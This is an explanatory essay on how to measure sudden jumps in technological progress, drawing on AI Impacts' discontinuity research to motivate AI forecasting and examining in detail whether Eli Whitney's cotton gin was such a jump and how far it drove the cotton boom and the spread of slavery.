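# Sudden Jumps in the History of Technology, from the Cotton Gin to AI

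## What counts as a jump in technological progress?

Technologies usually improve in small steps, but people remember a few inventions as having changed everything at once. A standard example is the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds that workers would otherwise have to pick out by hand. In 1793 Eli Whitney, a Yale graduate staying on a Georgia plantation, designed a gin with wire teeth that pulled the fibre through a slotted metal plate. In the usual telling, cotton was unprofitable across most of the American South before Whitney's machine and took over the region after it. The US National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)* gives this account, stating that one machine cleaned up to fifty pounds a day and that cotton became profitable "for the first time". The National Constitution Center's *The cotton gin* (2024) calls the invention "game-changing". A reviewer of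 the historian Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) found the same account in all five American history textbooks on the office bookshelf.

Lakwete and the historian Ariel Ron both think the textbooks are wrong. In *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* (Commonplace, 2025), Ron treats the Whitney legend as one example of a wider mistaken belief that innovation comes in "dramatic leaps and bounds" from lone inventors.

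The disagreement matters for thinking about the future of artificial intelligence. If one machine could remake an economy within a few years, an AI system might do the same, with no sign of it in the previous year's measurements. People dispute how likely that is, but both sides need to define "sudden" before they can use the gin, or any other case, as evidence.

### Why AI researchers began collecting cases

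AI Impacts, a project founded by researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, has made the most systematic attempt to define a jump in technological progress. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, its lead researcher, Grace (2015), gave a practical reason for starting this work. Forecasters can project a date for human-level AI from how fast AI performance is improving or how quickly machines are replacing workers, but these projections are much less useful if the last stretch comes in one jump. Knowing early whether to expect a jump helps forecasters decide which other evidence to gather.

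Some observers expected a sudden jump in AI. They argued that a single insight might lead to large gains in software, that nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, and that AI might speed up its own development. Grace regarded big jumps as exceptions in the history of technology and proposed to study them. Hsu put the motive more bluntly in the magazine article *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, writing that societies would have time to adapt to a steady rise in AI but might face huge problems with an abrupt one.

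In August 2015, AI Impacts offered the public $50 to $500 for each good historical example of a jump. It knew of only two at the time, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors (AI Impacts, 2015). It wanted cases with more than twenty times a normal year's progress, ideally within a single year, and on a broad measure (such as a whole category of software rather than one version of one program).

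*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) drew about ninety suggestions from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, and Google Images searches for abrupt-looking graphs. By its last substantial update, in April 2020, it had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Around fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished, often for lack of data. The 38 trends are far from a random sample because the team deliberately looked for jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats the share with jumps as a loose upper bound on the share in similar trends.

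### Measuring a jump in years

A metric is a quantity used to track a technology, and each technology has many. For ginning, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists, among others, the cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the number of injuries to ginners. An invention can cause a jump in one metric without improving another. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than TNT, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear sign that they gave more explosive power per dollar.

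Being free to choose the metric is also a problem, because anyone who wants to find a jump can invent a metric that has one. AI Impacts excluded such metrics, giving the example of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street in the weeks after their household discovered a cheap grocer.

The past trend is the rate at which the metric had been improving before the invention. A jump (AI Impacts' word is "discontinuity") is progress that arrives at least ten years earlier than the past trend implied. When the trend is a straight line, the calculation is:

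*size of jump in years = (new value − old value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed*

Suppose the last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the machine is a 95-year jump.

Because of the subtraction at the end, catching up after a stall does not count as a jump, even if it happens within a year. If the metric had stayed at 600 for a century and then risen to 800, the result would be 100 − 100, or zero.

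Many technologies grow by a percentage each year and not by a fixed amount, and then the calculation needs logarithms. At a steady growth rate *g*, a metric reaches its old value times *e*^(*gt*) after *t* years. Setting that equal to the new value and solving for *t* gives the years of progress that the new value represents:

*size of jump in years = ln(new value ÷ old value) ÷ g − years elapsed*

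Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *g* is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly percentage. For small percentages, *g* is almost the same as the percentage.

The result depends heavily on *g*. The logarithm of two is 0.693, so an invention that doubles the metric is worth about 1,390 years of progress in a field that had been improving by 0.05% a year, but only about 18 years in a field improving by 4% a year. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* gives these two rates, with warnings about thin data, as estimates of how fast gin productivity grew before and after a speed-up that seems to have begun in 1747. Whitney's gin came after the speed-up, which helps explain why its estimated jump is a fairly modest 10 to 25 years.

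A jump's size in years measures how far an invention exceeded its own field's usual pace of progress, so the same improvement counts as a larger jump in a slow-moving field than in a fast-moving one. In an extreme case, a technology that already doubles every year would need eleven doublings in a single year, an improvement of about 2,000 times, to register even a ten-year jump.

### How much depends on the choice of trend

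The AI Impacts researchers decided by eye what the past trend was, following some rules of thumb. They used a straight line unless the data curved upward, and leaned towards exponential growth when in doubt. They took the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch that seemed relevant, without fitting a line to all the points. They wanted at least two earlier measurements before judging a new one. They generally assumed a new, faster pace only after two surprising leaps in a row.

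These choices often make little difference to whether something counts as a jump. The atomic bomb, for example, counts on any reasonable trend. Grace estimated that explosive power per unit of weight doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, then more than eleven times at once. At one doubling every 550 years, eleven doublings would take about 6,000 years. The later AI Impacts estimate is about 7,000 years, and it is still over 3,000 if the trend is a straight line or the earliest gunpowder figure is left out.

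The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, is harder to classify. It weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against exponential growth in the size of British warships, it was a jump of around 400 years. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date, and against that curve AI Impacts calculates a jump of 11 or 13 years. The size of the jump depends on how much growth a well-informed observer should already have expected, which cannot be determined from the data.

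AI Impacts sorts its results by size, using thresholds set by convention. A moderate jump is worth between ten and one hundred years of past progress, and a large jump is worth at least one hundred.

A jump is called "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly does not belong to it. The label is needed because a formula will produce a number from any data, even a short or noisy series that several lines would fit equally well. If the earlier points were scattered, a new point that misses the line is not very surprising. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of counts of books and manuscripts, which have a data point only every fifty or one hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the best guess is unremarkable. A researcher judged each case without a statistical test, and fewer than a quarter of the measured jumps qualified as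 robust.

### Four different ways to be "revolutionary"

When people call an invention revolutionary, they may mean a jump, a change in the growth rate, fast but smooth progress, or large effects on society. Any of these can occur without the others. The hypothetical data series below show each one alone, with one measurement a year.

| What occurs | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Biggest jump by the formula |
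|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 133 | 134 | 135 | 29 years |
| Change in growth rate | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 112 | 2 years (too small to count) |
| Fast, smooth progress | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | none |
| Large social effects | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | none |

A technological jump can be large without mattering to anybody. Suppose the height of the tallest flagpole in some county rises by a foot a year, except for one year when somebody puts up a pole thirty feet taller than the last. That pole counts as a 29-year jump because it arrives 29 years earlier than the usual trend would predict.

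A change in growth rate is a lasting shift to faster or slower progress. In the second series, the builders go from adding one foot a year to adding three. No single year stands out, since even in year 4 the record is only two years ahead of the earlier trend. But by year 18 this record has passed the one with the jump, and the gap keeps growing.

A jump and a change of rate are easy to confuse when data are sparse. Suppose nobody had measured the second series between year 3 and year 13. The record would show thirty feet gained in ten years, and the formula would give a 20-year jump, even though the series had only climbed steadily at a new pace. Among real trends, Grace counted fifteen with a fairly sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace presented this as a quick observation that needed checking, and gaps in the data could explain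 some of the overlap.

Progress would be fast but smooth if the number of photographs that fit on a one-dollar memory chip doubled every year. The chip would hold 64 times as many after six years and about a thousand times as many after ten. That increase would astonish someone who had looked away for ten years, but not someone with the graph. Each doubling is exactly what the past trend implied for that year, so the formula gives a jump of zero every time.

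A hypothetical example for the last row is a country where hand millers grind 104 pounds of grain for a fixed fee. Each year, a steam mill can grind one more pound for the same fee, as it always has. In year 5 it passes 104 pounds, customers switch, and within a few years the hand millers are out of work. The upheaval is quick, even though the steam mill improved at a steady rate throughout.

Grace had the impression that an invention's fame is only loosely connected to the size of its jump. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, but by many measures Grace could find no larger ship from the next four decades or so. Penicillin transformed medicine, but the researchers found no jump from it in American syphilis deaths or cases.

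### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" classifies AI by its effects on society. It means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy.

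Karnofsky saw that this left a lot to judgment and added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of several ways. It might do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It might do, for about what a human costs, the work that made up more than half of the world's full-time jobs or total wages in 2016. Or AI-based surveillance or weapons might themselves become the main driver of the transition. None of these requires "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can match people at every intellectual task, so an AI that only sped up scientific research could qualify.

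The definition also doesn't specify the pace of progress. AI could become transformative after a jump on some important metric, or through steady gains that eventually cross a threshold, as the steam mill did.

The bar for "transformative AI" is very high, and higher than most people who encounter the term suppose. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that readers took the term to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. To correct them, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those from the Black Death and both world wars. Some researchers still use the term more loosely. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected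 four definitions from the research literature, one of which requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". They proposed separating levels of transformation, because electricity changed daily life almost everywhere but did not, on its own, alter the course of civilisation as the Industrial Revolution did.

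## Was Whitney's cotton gin a sudden jump?

Whitney's gin probably was a jump, though a fairly small one for such a famous invention. AI Impacts estimates that it was worth 10 to 25 years of progress in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. The jump was no larger because people had been improving gins for centuries, and another inventor had automated most of the job five years before Whitney.

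### Cleaning cotton before 1793

Two kinds of cotton grew in the American South. Long-staple cotton, such as the Sea Island variety, has a smooth black seed that separates easily from the fibre, but it grew well only near the coast. Short-staple cotton, which grew across the interior, has a fuzzy seed that the fibre clings to much harder. A gin's daily output could therefore depend on which kind of cotton went in, and people who reported outputs often didn't say which kind it was.

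The oldest method was to pull the fibre from the seed with thumb and finger. For short-staple cotton, History Weblog's *Eli Whitney Patents Cotton Gin* (2020) gives the usual task as four pounds of clean fibre a week for each head of a family, on top of field work.

The first gin was a single roller. *Development of the Cotton Gin* (Hughs, Holt and colleagues, 2020) describes how the ginner spread cotton on a flat stone or board and rolled a thin rod over it, pressing down to squeeze the seeds away from the fibre. Doing this without crushing the seeds took strength and practice, and a day's work yielded about a pound.

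The hand-cranked roller gin, or churka, had two thin rollers in a frame, turning in opposite directions. They drew the fibre through a gap too narrow for the seeds, which dropped away. The gin produced about five pounds a day. Colonists in mainland North America were using gins of this type by 1750 and probably earlier.

In the foot gin, a pedal and heavy flywheels turned the rollers, so the ginner had both hands free to feed in cotton. Bennett, in *What is Roller Cotton Ginning* (republished 2009), gives a typical output of about 30 pounds a day, and 70 for a model that a Mr Krebs built on the Gulf coast in 1772. Pedalling took strength and skill, and it could injure the ginner. The historian Angela Lakwete writes that good foot ginners were the most valuable men a planter owned or hired.

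Barrel gins used animals or a water wheel to turn several pairs of rollers at once. Workers no longer had to turn the rollers themselves, but the gins saved hardly any labour, because each pair still needed its own person to feed it. Bennett reports that gins with five pairs of rollers yielded 135 pounds a day, or 27 pounds a pair, which is no better than a foot gin. Barrel gins were also dangerous, since nobody could stop the oxen or the water wheel quickly.

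Joseph Eve, an American-born inventor living in the Bahamas, solved the feeding problem in 1788. An attendant dropped handfuls of cotton onto a wire grating, and moving boards with metal teeth lifted it to the rollers, which were over three feet long and spun about 500 times a minute. Bennett quotes an 1844 letter in which the Georgia planter Thomas Spalding recalled that Eve guaranteed buyers 250 to 300 pounds a day in fine weather. Ordinary workers could run the machine, but it was expensive and "notoriously finicky". It also needed horses, wind or water to power it, and a building strong enough to stand the shaking. Lakwete writes that Eve's gin raised output without changing the quality of the fibre, but Spalding remembered cotton buyers complaining that the teeth crimped it. Eve's former workmen built faster copies that sometimes reached 600 pounds a day but damaged the fibre more.

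### Whitney's teeth and Holmes's saws

Whitney's gin separated cotton from its seeds by pulling the fibres instead of pinching them as earlier gins did. A worker filled a box with cotton and turned a wooden cylinder studded with wire teeth. The teeth dragged the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds, and a spinning brush swept the clean cotton off the other side. The teeth tended to work loose, and the worker had to stop and dig out the bare seeds before refilling the box.

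Hodgen Holmes of Augusta, Georgia, patented a version in 1796 that fixed both problems. He replaced the wires with circular saw blades and opened the bottom of the box, so that seeds fell out while the machine kept running. A judge in one of Whitney's patent cases dismissed the saws as only "a more convenient mode of making the same thing", according to Denison Olmsted's *Memoir of Eli Whitney, Esq* (1846). But that remark applied only to the teeth, and being able to run without stopping was a separate improvement. Short-staple gins still follow Holmes's design.

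Both machines tore the fibre, which made it harder to spin, and textile makers complained. Yet Whitney claimed in his patent application, the *Cotton gin petition* of June 1793, that the new gin left fewer broken seeds and impurities and that people considered its cotton more valuable. The cotton may well have been both cleaner and shorter in fibre. Growers of long-staple cotton had the most to lose from torn fibre, because buyers paid them for length, so they mostly kept their roller gins.

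The table gives outputs per machine, not per worker. The figures come from different decades and are rough.

| Method | Clean cotton per day | Cotton it suited | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single roller | about 1 lb | both kinds | slow; took strength and skill |
| Hand-cranked roller gin | about 5 lb | both kinds | slow |
| Foot gin | 25–30 lb | both kinds | needed a strong, skilled ginner; risk of injury |
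| Barrel gin with five pairs of rollers | about 135 lb | both kinds | one feeder per pair; hard to stop |
| Eve's gin (1788) | 250–300 lb | mainly long-staple | expensive; unreliable; needed animals, wind or water |
| Whitney's first gin, turned by hand (1793) | 50–80 lb | short-staple | tore fibre; stopped for every refill |
| Later saw gins | 600–900 lb | short-staple | tore fibre; usually needed animals or water |

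Roller gins seem to have cleaned short-staple cotton before Whitney's gin, though traditional accounts credit his as the first that could. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cotton Gins*, for instance, describes the hand-cranked roller gin as "useless" for short-staple cotton. But growers first planted Sea Island cotton on the Georgia coast in 1785, and Hughs and colleagues conclude that before then colonists were using rollers on the fuzzy-seeded, short-staple kind. In 2007 they watched a woman in Mali clean fuzzy-seeded cotton with a single roller.

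So rollers worked on short-staple cotton, though perhaps slowly. Planters wanted something faster. In a September 1793 letter to his father, Whitney recalled hearing guests at the Georgia plantation say that ginning was extremely difficult and agree that a quick machine would be a great thing for the country.

### Where "fifty pounds a day" comes from

The figure of fifty pounds a day in many accounts of the gin comes from a letter Whitney wrote to Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, who had asked for details of the machine. PBS's *Eli Whitney's cotton gin* dates the letter to 24 November 1793. Whitney described a gin that one man turned by hand, with a cylinder just over two feet long, and wrote that one Black labourer's daily task was to produce fifty pounds of clean short-staple cotton.

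Olmsted quotes the letter only up to that point. Hughs and colleagues quote the sentences that follow, which change the meaning. The man usually finished the fifty pounds by one in the afternoon and earned extra pay for anything beyond it. For ten or fifteen days in a row, he had cleaned 60 to 80 pounds a day and still left before sunset. Fifty pounds was thus a quota, though the National Archives presents it as a maximum. Whitney also thought people could easily build the machine three times as large.

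The size of the improvement depends on what Whitney's gin is compared with. The Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies* compares it with picking out seeds by hand, and calculates that one small gin did several hundred hours' work in a day. Fifty pounds is ten times the output of a hand-cranked roller gin, but only about double that of a foot gin.

Whitney tended to choose comparisons that flattered his gin. In a letter of September 1793, he claimed that one man using it could clean ten times as much cotton as by any method "before known". That is true compared with the five-pound roller gin, but not the foot gin. He also wrote that a man with a horse would outdo fifty men on the old machines, and his patent petition makes nearly the same claim, that two people could replace a hundred. Lakwete takes the hundred to be foot ginners cleaning 25 pounds each, which implies 1,250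 pounds per person on the new gin. AI Impacts found this figure too outlandish to use, since slightly later estimates are below 400 pounds.

But the petition gives no weights. If Whitney was again thinking of the five-pound gin, the hundred workers would have cleaned 500 pounds in total, or 250 for each person on the new machine. This is a guess about what Whitney meant, but it would make the fifty-fold claim consistent with both the letter to Jefferson and the later reports. Ron's Commonplace essay treats fifty-fold as an exaggeration and adds that even a tenth of it would have been significant.

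### How AI Impacts reached its estimate

AI Impacts collected claims about how much cotton one person could clean in a day with different gins, many of them from Lakwete's book. Most were second-hand or third-hand. It sorted the claims into credible and not credible, but warned that this sorting was unreliable. Few of the credible claims beat every earlier credible one. The last three to do so before modern times were for the foot gin in 1747, Eve's gin in 1788 and an improved version of Whitney's gin two years after the original.

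The improved gin came out as a 23-year jump. Since it arrived seven years after Eve's, it must have been worth about 30 years of progress at the past rate of roughly 4% a year. Thirty years at that rate is slightly more than a tripling, so the calculation is approximately:

*ln(3.2) ÷ 0.039 − 7 = 23 years*

AI Impacts had no believable figure for the original machine of 1793, so it worked out limits instead. The original can't have been better than the improved version. If it was just as good, it delivered 30 years of progress in the five years after Eve's gin, a jump of 25 years. If it accounted for only half of the improvement, the jump was 13 years, and the later version no longer counts as a jump on its own. AI Impacts thought the original accounted for at least half, and so estimated the jump at 10 to 25 years.

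Bennett's figures provide a rough check. Saw gins cleaned 600 to 900 pounds a day and Eve's gin cleaned 250 to 300, so the saw gins were 2 to 3.6 times as productive. With the same dates and growth rate, that is a jump of 11 to 26 years. The match is partly luck, because Bennett's numbers are for whole machines and the saw gins may date from well after 1795.

The same method makes the foot gin and Eve's gin look like jumps of over a thousand years each. Neither result is secure, because the early records are so sparse that several smaller improvements could have gone unrecorded and now look like one jump. AI Impacts suspected that it was missing a lot.

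Whitney's gin counts as a much smaller jump than Eve's mainly because the researchers measured it against a faster trend. They switched to a new trend only after a second surprising leap, so they still compared Eve's gin with the slow centuries before the foot gin, but compared Whitney's with the 4% rate. Against the earlier rate of 0.05% a year, the same tripling would count as a jump of more than two thousand years.

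The faster trend seems the right one to use, because inventors were busy working on gins in the decades before Whitney. Krebs's gin dates from 1772, and in 1777 Kinsey Burden of South Carolina was making rollers out of old gun barrels. A well-informed planter in 1790 would have expected gins to keep improving, though perhaps not by so much so quickly.

### Pounds per day and the value of the cotton

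Planters wanted to turn their crop into money as cheaply as possible, and pounds per person per day measures only part of that. AI Impacts would have preferred to track the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, but found no good data.

A made-up example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a ginner costs 50 cents a day and cotton sells for 30 cents a pound. With a foot gin that cleans 25 pounds a day, ginning costs two cents a pound. A new gin that cleans 250 pounds a day cuts this to a fifth of a cent. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but the planter saves only 1.8 cents a pound. If the new gin also tears the fibre, lowering the price to 28 cents, the planter is worse off even before paying for the machine and a horse.

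The real adjustments to the output figures don't all favour Whitney's gin. Eve's gin looks better in pounds per person than it was in practice, because that measure leaves out the purchase price and the animals. Foot gins also look too good, since they needed skilled men and sometimes hurt them. Both points make Whitney's gin a bigger improvement on its rivals than the output figures suggest, as does its ability to clean short-staple cotton quickly. Mills needed time to adapt to that cotton, though, and the encyclopedia entry *Cotton Gin* describes American and British spinning machinery changing over the years to suit the shorter fibres. Whitney's gin also damaged the fibre, which counts against it, but nobody has put a price on that damage for the 1790s.

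AI Impacts doubted that the gin was a large jump in cost per dollar's worth of cotton but thought it could have been a moderate one. That conclusion is tentative and depends partly on which gins planters used.

### How quickly planters switched

AI Impacts reports that most plantations had one of the new gins within five years. The claim comes from John Hebron Moore's history of farming in Mississippi. Daniel Clark, a planter, built the first saw gin there in 1795 from a traveller's drawings, and by 1800 almost every Mississippi plantation had one.

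Evidence from further east is less precise but shows the same thing. In April 1799 Whitney's business partner, Phineas Miller, complained that people had put up unlicensed gins in every part of Georgia. Two years later Whitney found their use in South Carolina "amazingly extensive". Both men had money at stake, but Miller was admitting that the business had failed in Georgia, which makes his complaint easier to believe. In 1802 and 1803 North Carolina and Tennessee each passed a yearly tax on every saw in a cotton gin, which would have made little sense if saw gins were rare.

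Lakwete found that the older foot gins remained in use until the mid-1860s, and AI Impacts took this as a sign that, for at least some growers, the saw gin was not radically better.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Growers of long-staple cotton had good reason to keep their rollers, even if saws worked well for everybody else. In 1840 they were still cleaning only about 25 pounds a day on each machine, and the improvement they eventually adopted was a faster roller gin, which Fones McCarthy patented that year. A small grower might also have kept a foot gin because it was cheap, at about ten dollars in 1827. And people sometimes keep using a plainly worse method for generations. AI Impacts cites an 1879 report that workers in parts of India had still been picking out seeds by hand some twenty years earlier, although India had used roller gins for centuries.

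Some short-staple growers also used roller gins, which is better evidence against a large advantage. Eve moved to Charleston around 1802 and found buyers for the self-feeding gin, some of whom used it on short-staple cotton. According to Lakwete, makers of roller gins and saw gins competed for the short-staple market through the first two decades of the nineteenth century. The passages AI Impacts quotes from her don't give market shares, so it is hard to tell how close the contest was. Hughs and colleagues, who are engineers and not historians, write that the saw gin soon became the main American type as short-staple cotton took over. The saw gin seems to have spread within a few years but taken much longer to replace its rivals.

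### Lakwete's case for continuity

Lakwete rejects the idea that 1794, the year of Whitney's patent, was a turning point. She traces the traditional account to Miller and to the judge in the patent cases, and argues that it reduced two hundred years of American cotton growing to one moment. Her book won the Society for the History of Technology's prize for the best scholarly book in its field. According to the prize citation, printed in *The Edelstein Prize* (2004), she set out to overturn the myth that the South before the Civil War was technologically passive and stagnant. Her history of the earlier gins implies that ginning was not the bottleneck that heroic accounts of Whitney describe.

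Part of her evidence is about demand. The British textile industry grew from the sixteenth century through the eighteenth without any change in how gins worked. Roller gins supplied enough of the long, clean cotton that the mills wanted. American planters responded to the demand by growing more cotton. Cotton output was already rising quickly before 1793.

She also shows that machines took over the ginner's skills gradually. The single roller replaced the pinch of finger and thumb. A frame and crank then removed the need for skill in handling the roller, the pedal freed the ginner's hands, and animals and water replaced the ginner's strength. Eve's feeder mechanised what was left. Whitney joined this process late and took a different approach by abandoning rollers.

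None of this rules out a jump in output. Lakwete herself calls the new gin "as unexpected as it was unprecedented" and writes that it "filled a vacuum", because most planters had never bought a barrel gin or one of Eve's and were still using foot gins. AI Impacts noted that she may not mean a smooth line on a graph by "continuity". She is describing an industry that was already growing and mechanising, which could still get an unusually good new machine.

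AI Impacts also compares Whitney's gin with the best earlier machine, which few planters owned. By that comparison, output per person roughly tripled within seven years. But a planter who replaced a foot gin with a horse-driven saw gin would have raised output from about 25 pounds per worker to perhaps 250 or more. The change was sudden and very large for that planter, even though a machine with much of the same advantage had been on sale since before Whitney reached Georgia.

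## Did the gin cause the cotton boom and the spread of slavery?

The saw gin probably helped cause both the cotton boom and the spread of slavery, but it can't account for either by itself. American cotton output was already growing very fast in the years just before Whitney's machine, and the growth rate did not rise after it. Output rose from 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to more than two billion in 1859, which also required British spinning mills, land seized from Native nations, cotton plants that were easier to pick, and the forced labour of nearly two million people.

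### Output before and after 1793

| Year | Output (million lb) | Cotton exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1787 | – | 16,350 lb (to Liverpool) |
| 1790 | 1.5 | 14,000 lb (to Liverpool) |
| 1793 | 5 | – |
| 1795 | 8 | – |
| 1800 | 35 | about 18 million lb |
| 1810 | 85 | – |
| 1820 | 160 | – |
| 1835 | over 500 | nearly 55% of all US exports |
| 1839 | 790 | – |
| 1849 | 990 | – |
| 1859 | 2,150 | over 60% of all US exports (1860) |

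Most of the early output figures come from the agricultural historian Lewis Cecil Gray, whose series appears in Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830*. The 1793 figure is from Bay Path University's *Cotton is King*, and CCCOnline's *The Rise of “King” Cotton* gives the 1835 output and both export shares. The last three output figures are census counts from Olmstead and Rhode's *Cotton-acreage and production*, converted at 400 pounds to the bale. History Weblog lists the Liverpool shipments, and the 1800 export figure is from the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* (2020).

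Gray's numbers look more exact than they are. He gives 3,135 bales for 1790 and 73,145 for 1800. At about 478 pounds of fibre per bale, those figures come to almost exactly 1.5 million and 35 million pounds. They seem to be round estimates that somebody later divided by the weight of a bale.

Taken at face value, the figures show output growing by about 49% a year from 1790 to 1793, then by about 33% a year until 1801, when it reached 48 million pounds according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Cotton Crop for United States*. Growth then averaged roughly 7% a year until the Civil War. The only clear change in the growth rate is therefore the slowdown after 1801, eight years after Whitney's gin. Cotton seems to take off after the gin on an ordinary graph because 33% growth in a large crop adds many more pounds than 49% growth in a tiny one.

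AI Impacts also found that cotton production grew about as fast just before 1793 as just after. But Gray's series has only one figure from before the gin, so AI Impacts extended it backwards using exports. Liverpool received 900 pounds of American cotton in 1786, 58,500 in 1788 and 127,500 in 1789. Shipments then fell to 14,000 pounds in 1790 and recovered to 189,500 in 1791. The trend looks continuous only without the 1790 figure, and the compiler of the Liverpool list could only suggest a crop failure to explain it. The amounts are also so small that a few merchants could have changed the growth rate by themselves. The American cotton that reached Liverpool in 1789 would have filled fewer than 300 bales.

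This evidence is good enough to reject the story that American cotton stagnated until Whitney invented his gin, but much too weak to show that the gin made no difference. The 1793 crop was almost all roller-ginned Sea Island cotton, output of which had to grow more slowly once planters ran out of coastal land. If short-staple cotton took over at about that point, total output could have risen smoothly even though most of the later growth depended on a faster gin. AI Impacts similarly noted that other bottlenecks might have delayed the gin's effect on national output.

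### What the gin did for slavery

The Bill of Rights Institute gives the usual account, which is that the gin "helped ensure the survival and growth of slavery". As tobacco declined in the Chesapeake region, it says, slaveholders there sold people to cotton planters further south, and a large interstate slave trade developed.

The federal census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860, an increase of about 2.5% a year. The number working on farms in cotton-growing counties rose faster, by 4.2% a year from 1800 to 1860, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (2008). This was partly because more counties took up cotton and partly because slaveholders moved people to them. Lumen Learning reports that by 1850, 1.8 million of the 3.2 million enslaved people in the slave states were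 producing cotton.

Baptist (2016), in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, estimates that slaveholders and traders forced one million people into the new cotton regions. One was Charles Ball, a skilled worker in Maryland with a wife and children, who had hoped to buy his freedom. In 1805 a trader bought him and marched him 500 miles in wrist and neck irons to a cotton plantation in South Carolina.

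A machine that saves labour at one step can raise the demand for labour at the others, and slave prices suggest that this happened with the gin. In Olmstead and Rhode's figures, the price of young enslaved men rose by about 2.5% a year between 1804 and 1820, after adjusting for inflation, even though the price of cotton hardly changed.

But nothing about the gin required enslaved workers. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes the economic historian Gavin Wright's explanation that early cotton growers used slave labour "because they were already slave owners" and wanted a replacement for declining crops such as tobacco and indigo. Wright thinks history, not technology, tied cotton to slavery. In *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy* (2022), he even doubts that the South grew more cotton than free family farmers would have grown on the same land.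 Nobody can test that, but his point that the growers already owned slaves is persuasive, and it limits how much the gin can explain. The gin made inland cotton more profitable, while American law and the existing ownership of people determined who would be forced to grow it.

### Spinning machines and British demand

Planters wanted a faster gin because British mill owners wanted more cotton. To make yarn, a spinner draws out a loose strand of fibre and twists it so that it holds together. A person at a spinning wheel could usually make only one thread at a time. Three inventions changed that in the decades before Whitney's gin.

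James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from about 1764, let one worker spin several threads at once. The worker pulled back a sliding bar to stretch the strands and turned a wheel that spun a row of spindles to twist them. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, stretched the strands between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before. It ran on water power and made a stronger thread than the jenny. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined the two methods. Rollers fed the strands to a row of spindles on a carriage, which moved away to stretch them further as they twisted. The resulting yarn was both fine and strong.

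Harold Catling, in *The Spinning Mule* (1970), estimated how many hours of work it took to spin 100 pounds of cotton:

| Method | Date | Hours per 100 lb |
|---|---|---|
| Indian hand spinners | 18th century | over 50,000 |
| Crompton's mule | 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles | about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Mule with some water or steam power | about 1795 | 300 |
| Roberts's automatic mule | about 1825 | 135 |

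These figures are for fine yarn, and coarse yarn took far less time to spin by hand. Even so, ginning appears to have been a small part of the work when cotton was spun by hand. A hand-cranked roller gin that cleaned five pounds a day took about twenty days, or 200 hours, to clean 100 pounds, compared with 50,000 hours for spinning. By 1795 spinning took only 300 hours, and a slow gin could add two-thirds as much again. Mechanised spinning therefore made cotton cheaper to use but made slow ginning a more serious problem.

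Cotton prices help separate the effects of demand and supply. If better gins had been the main force after 1800, the price of cotton should have fallen as output grew. Olmstead and Rhode's data show that from 1800 to 1820 output grew by 7.6% a year while the inflation-adjusted price stayed almost flat, so demand must have grown about as fast as supply. From 1820 to 1840 output grew by 7% a year and the price fell by 2.6% a year, as one would expect if cotton was becoming cheaper to produce, but by then the saw gin was nearly thirty years old.

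British demand doesn't explain why American planters supplied over 80% of the cotton used in Europe and America by the 1850s. British mills also bought cotton from the West Indies, Brazil, India and Egypt.

### Land taken from Native nations

American planters could expand because the United States kept taking land that suited cotton. Baptist describes slaveholders and their allies turning some 800,000 square miles, inhabited almost entirely by about 50,000 Native Americans, into slave country between 1787 and the Civil War. They dispossessed six Native nations and pushed out two European empires and two newly independent states.

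Cotton growing moved west quickly. The Old South (Virginia, the Carolinas and Georgia) grew more than 95% of American cotton until the early 1810s, but less than half by 1833 and less than a quarter by 1859.

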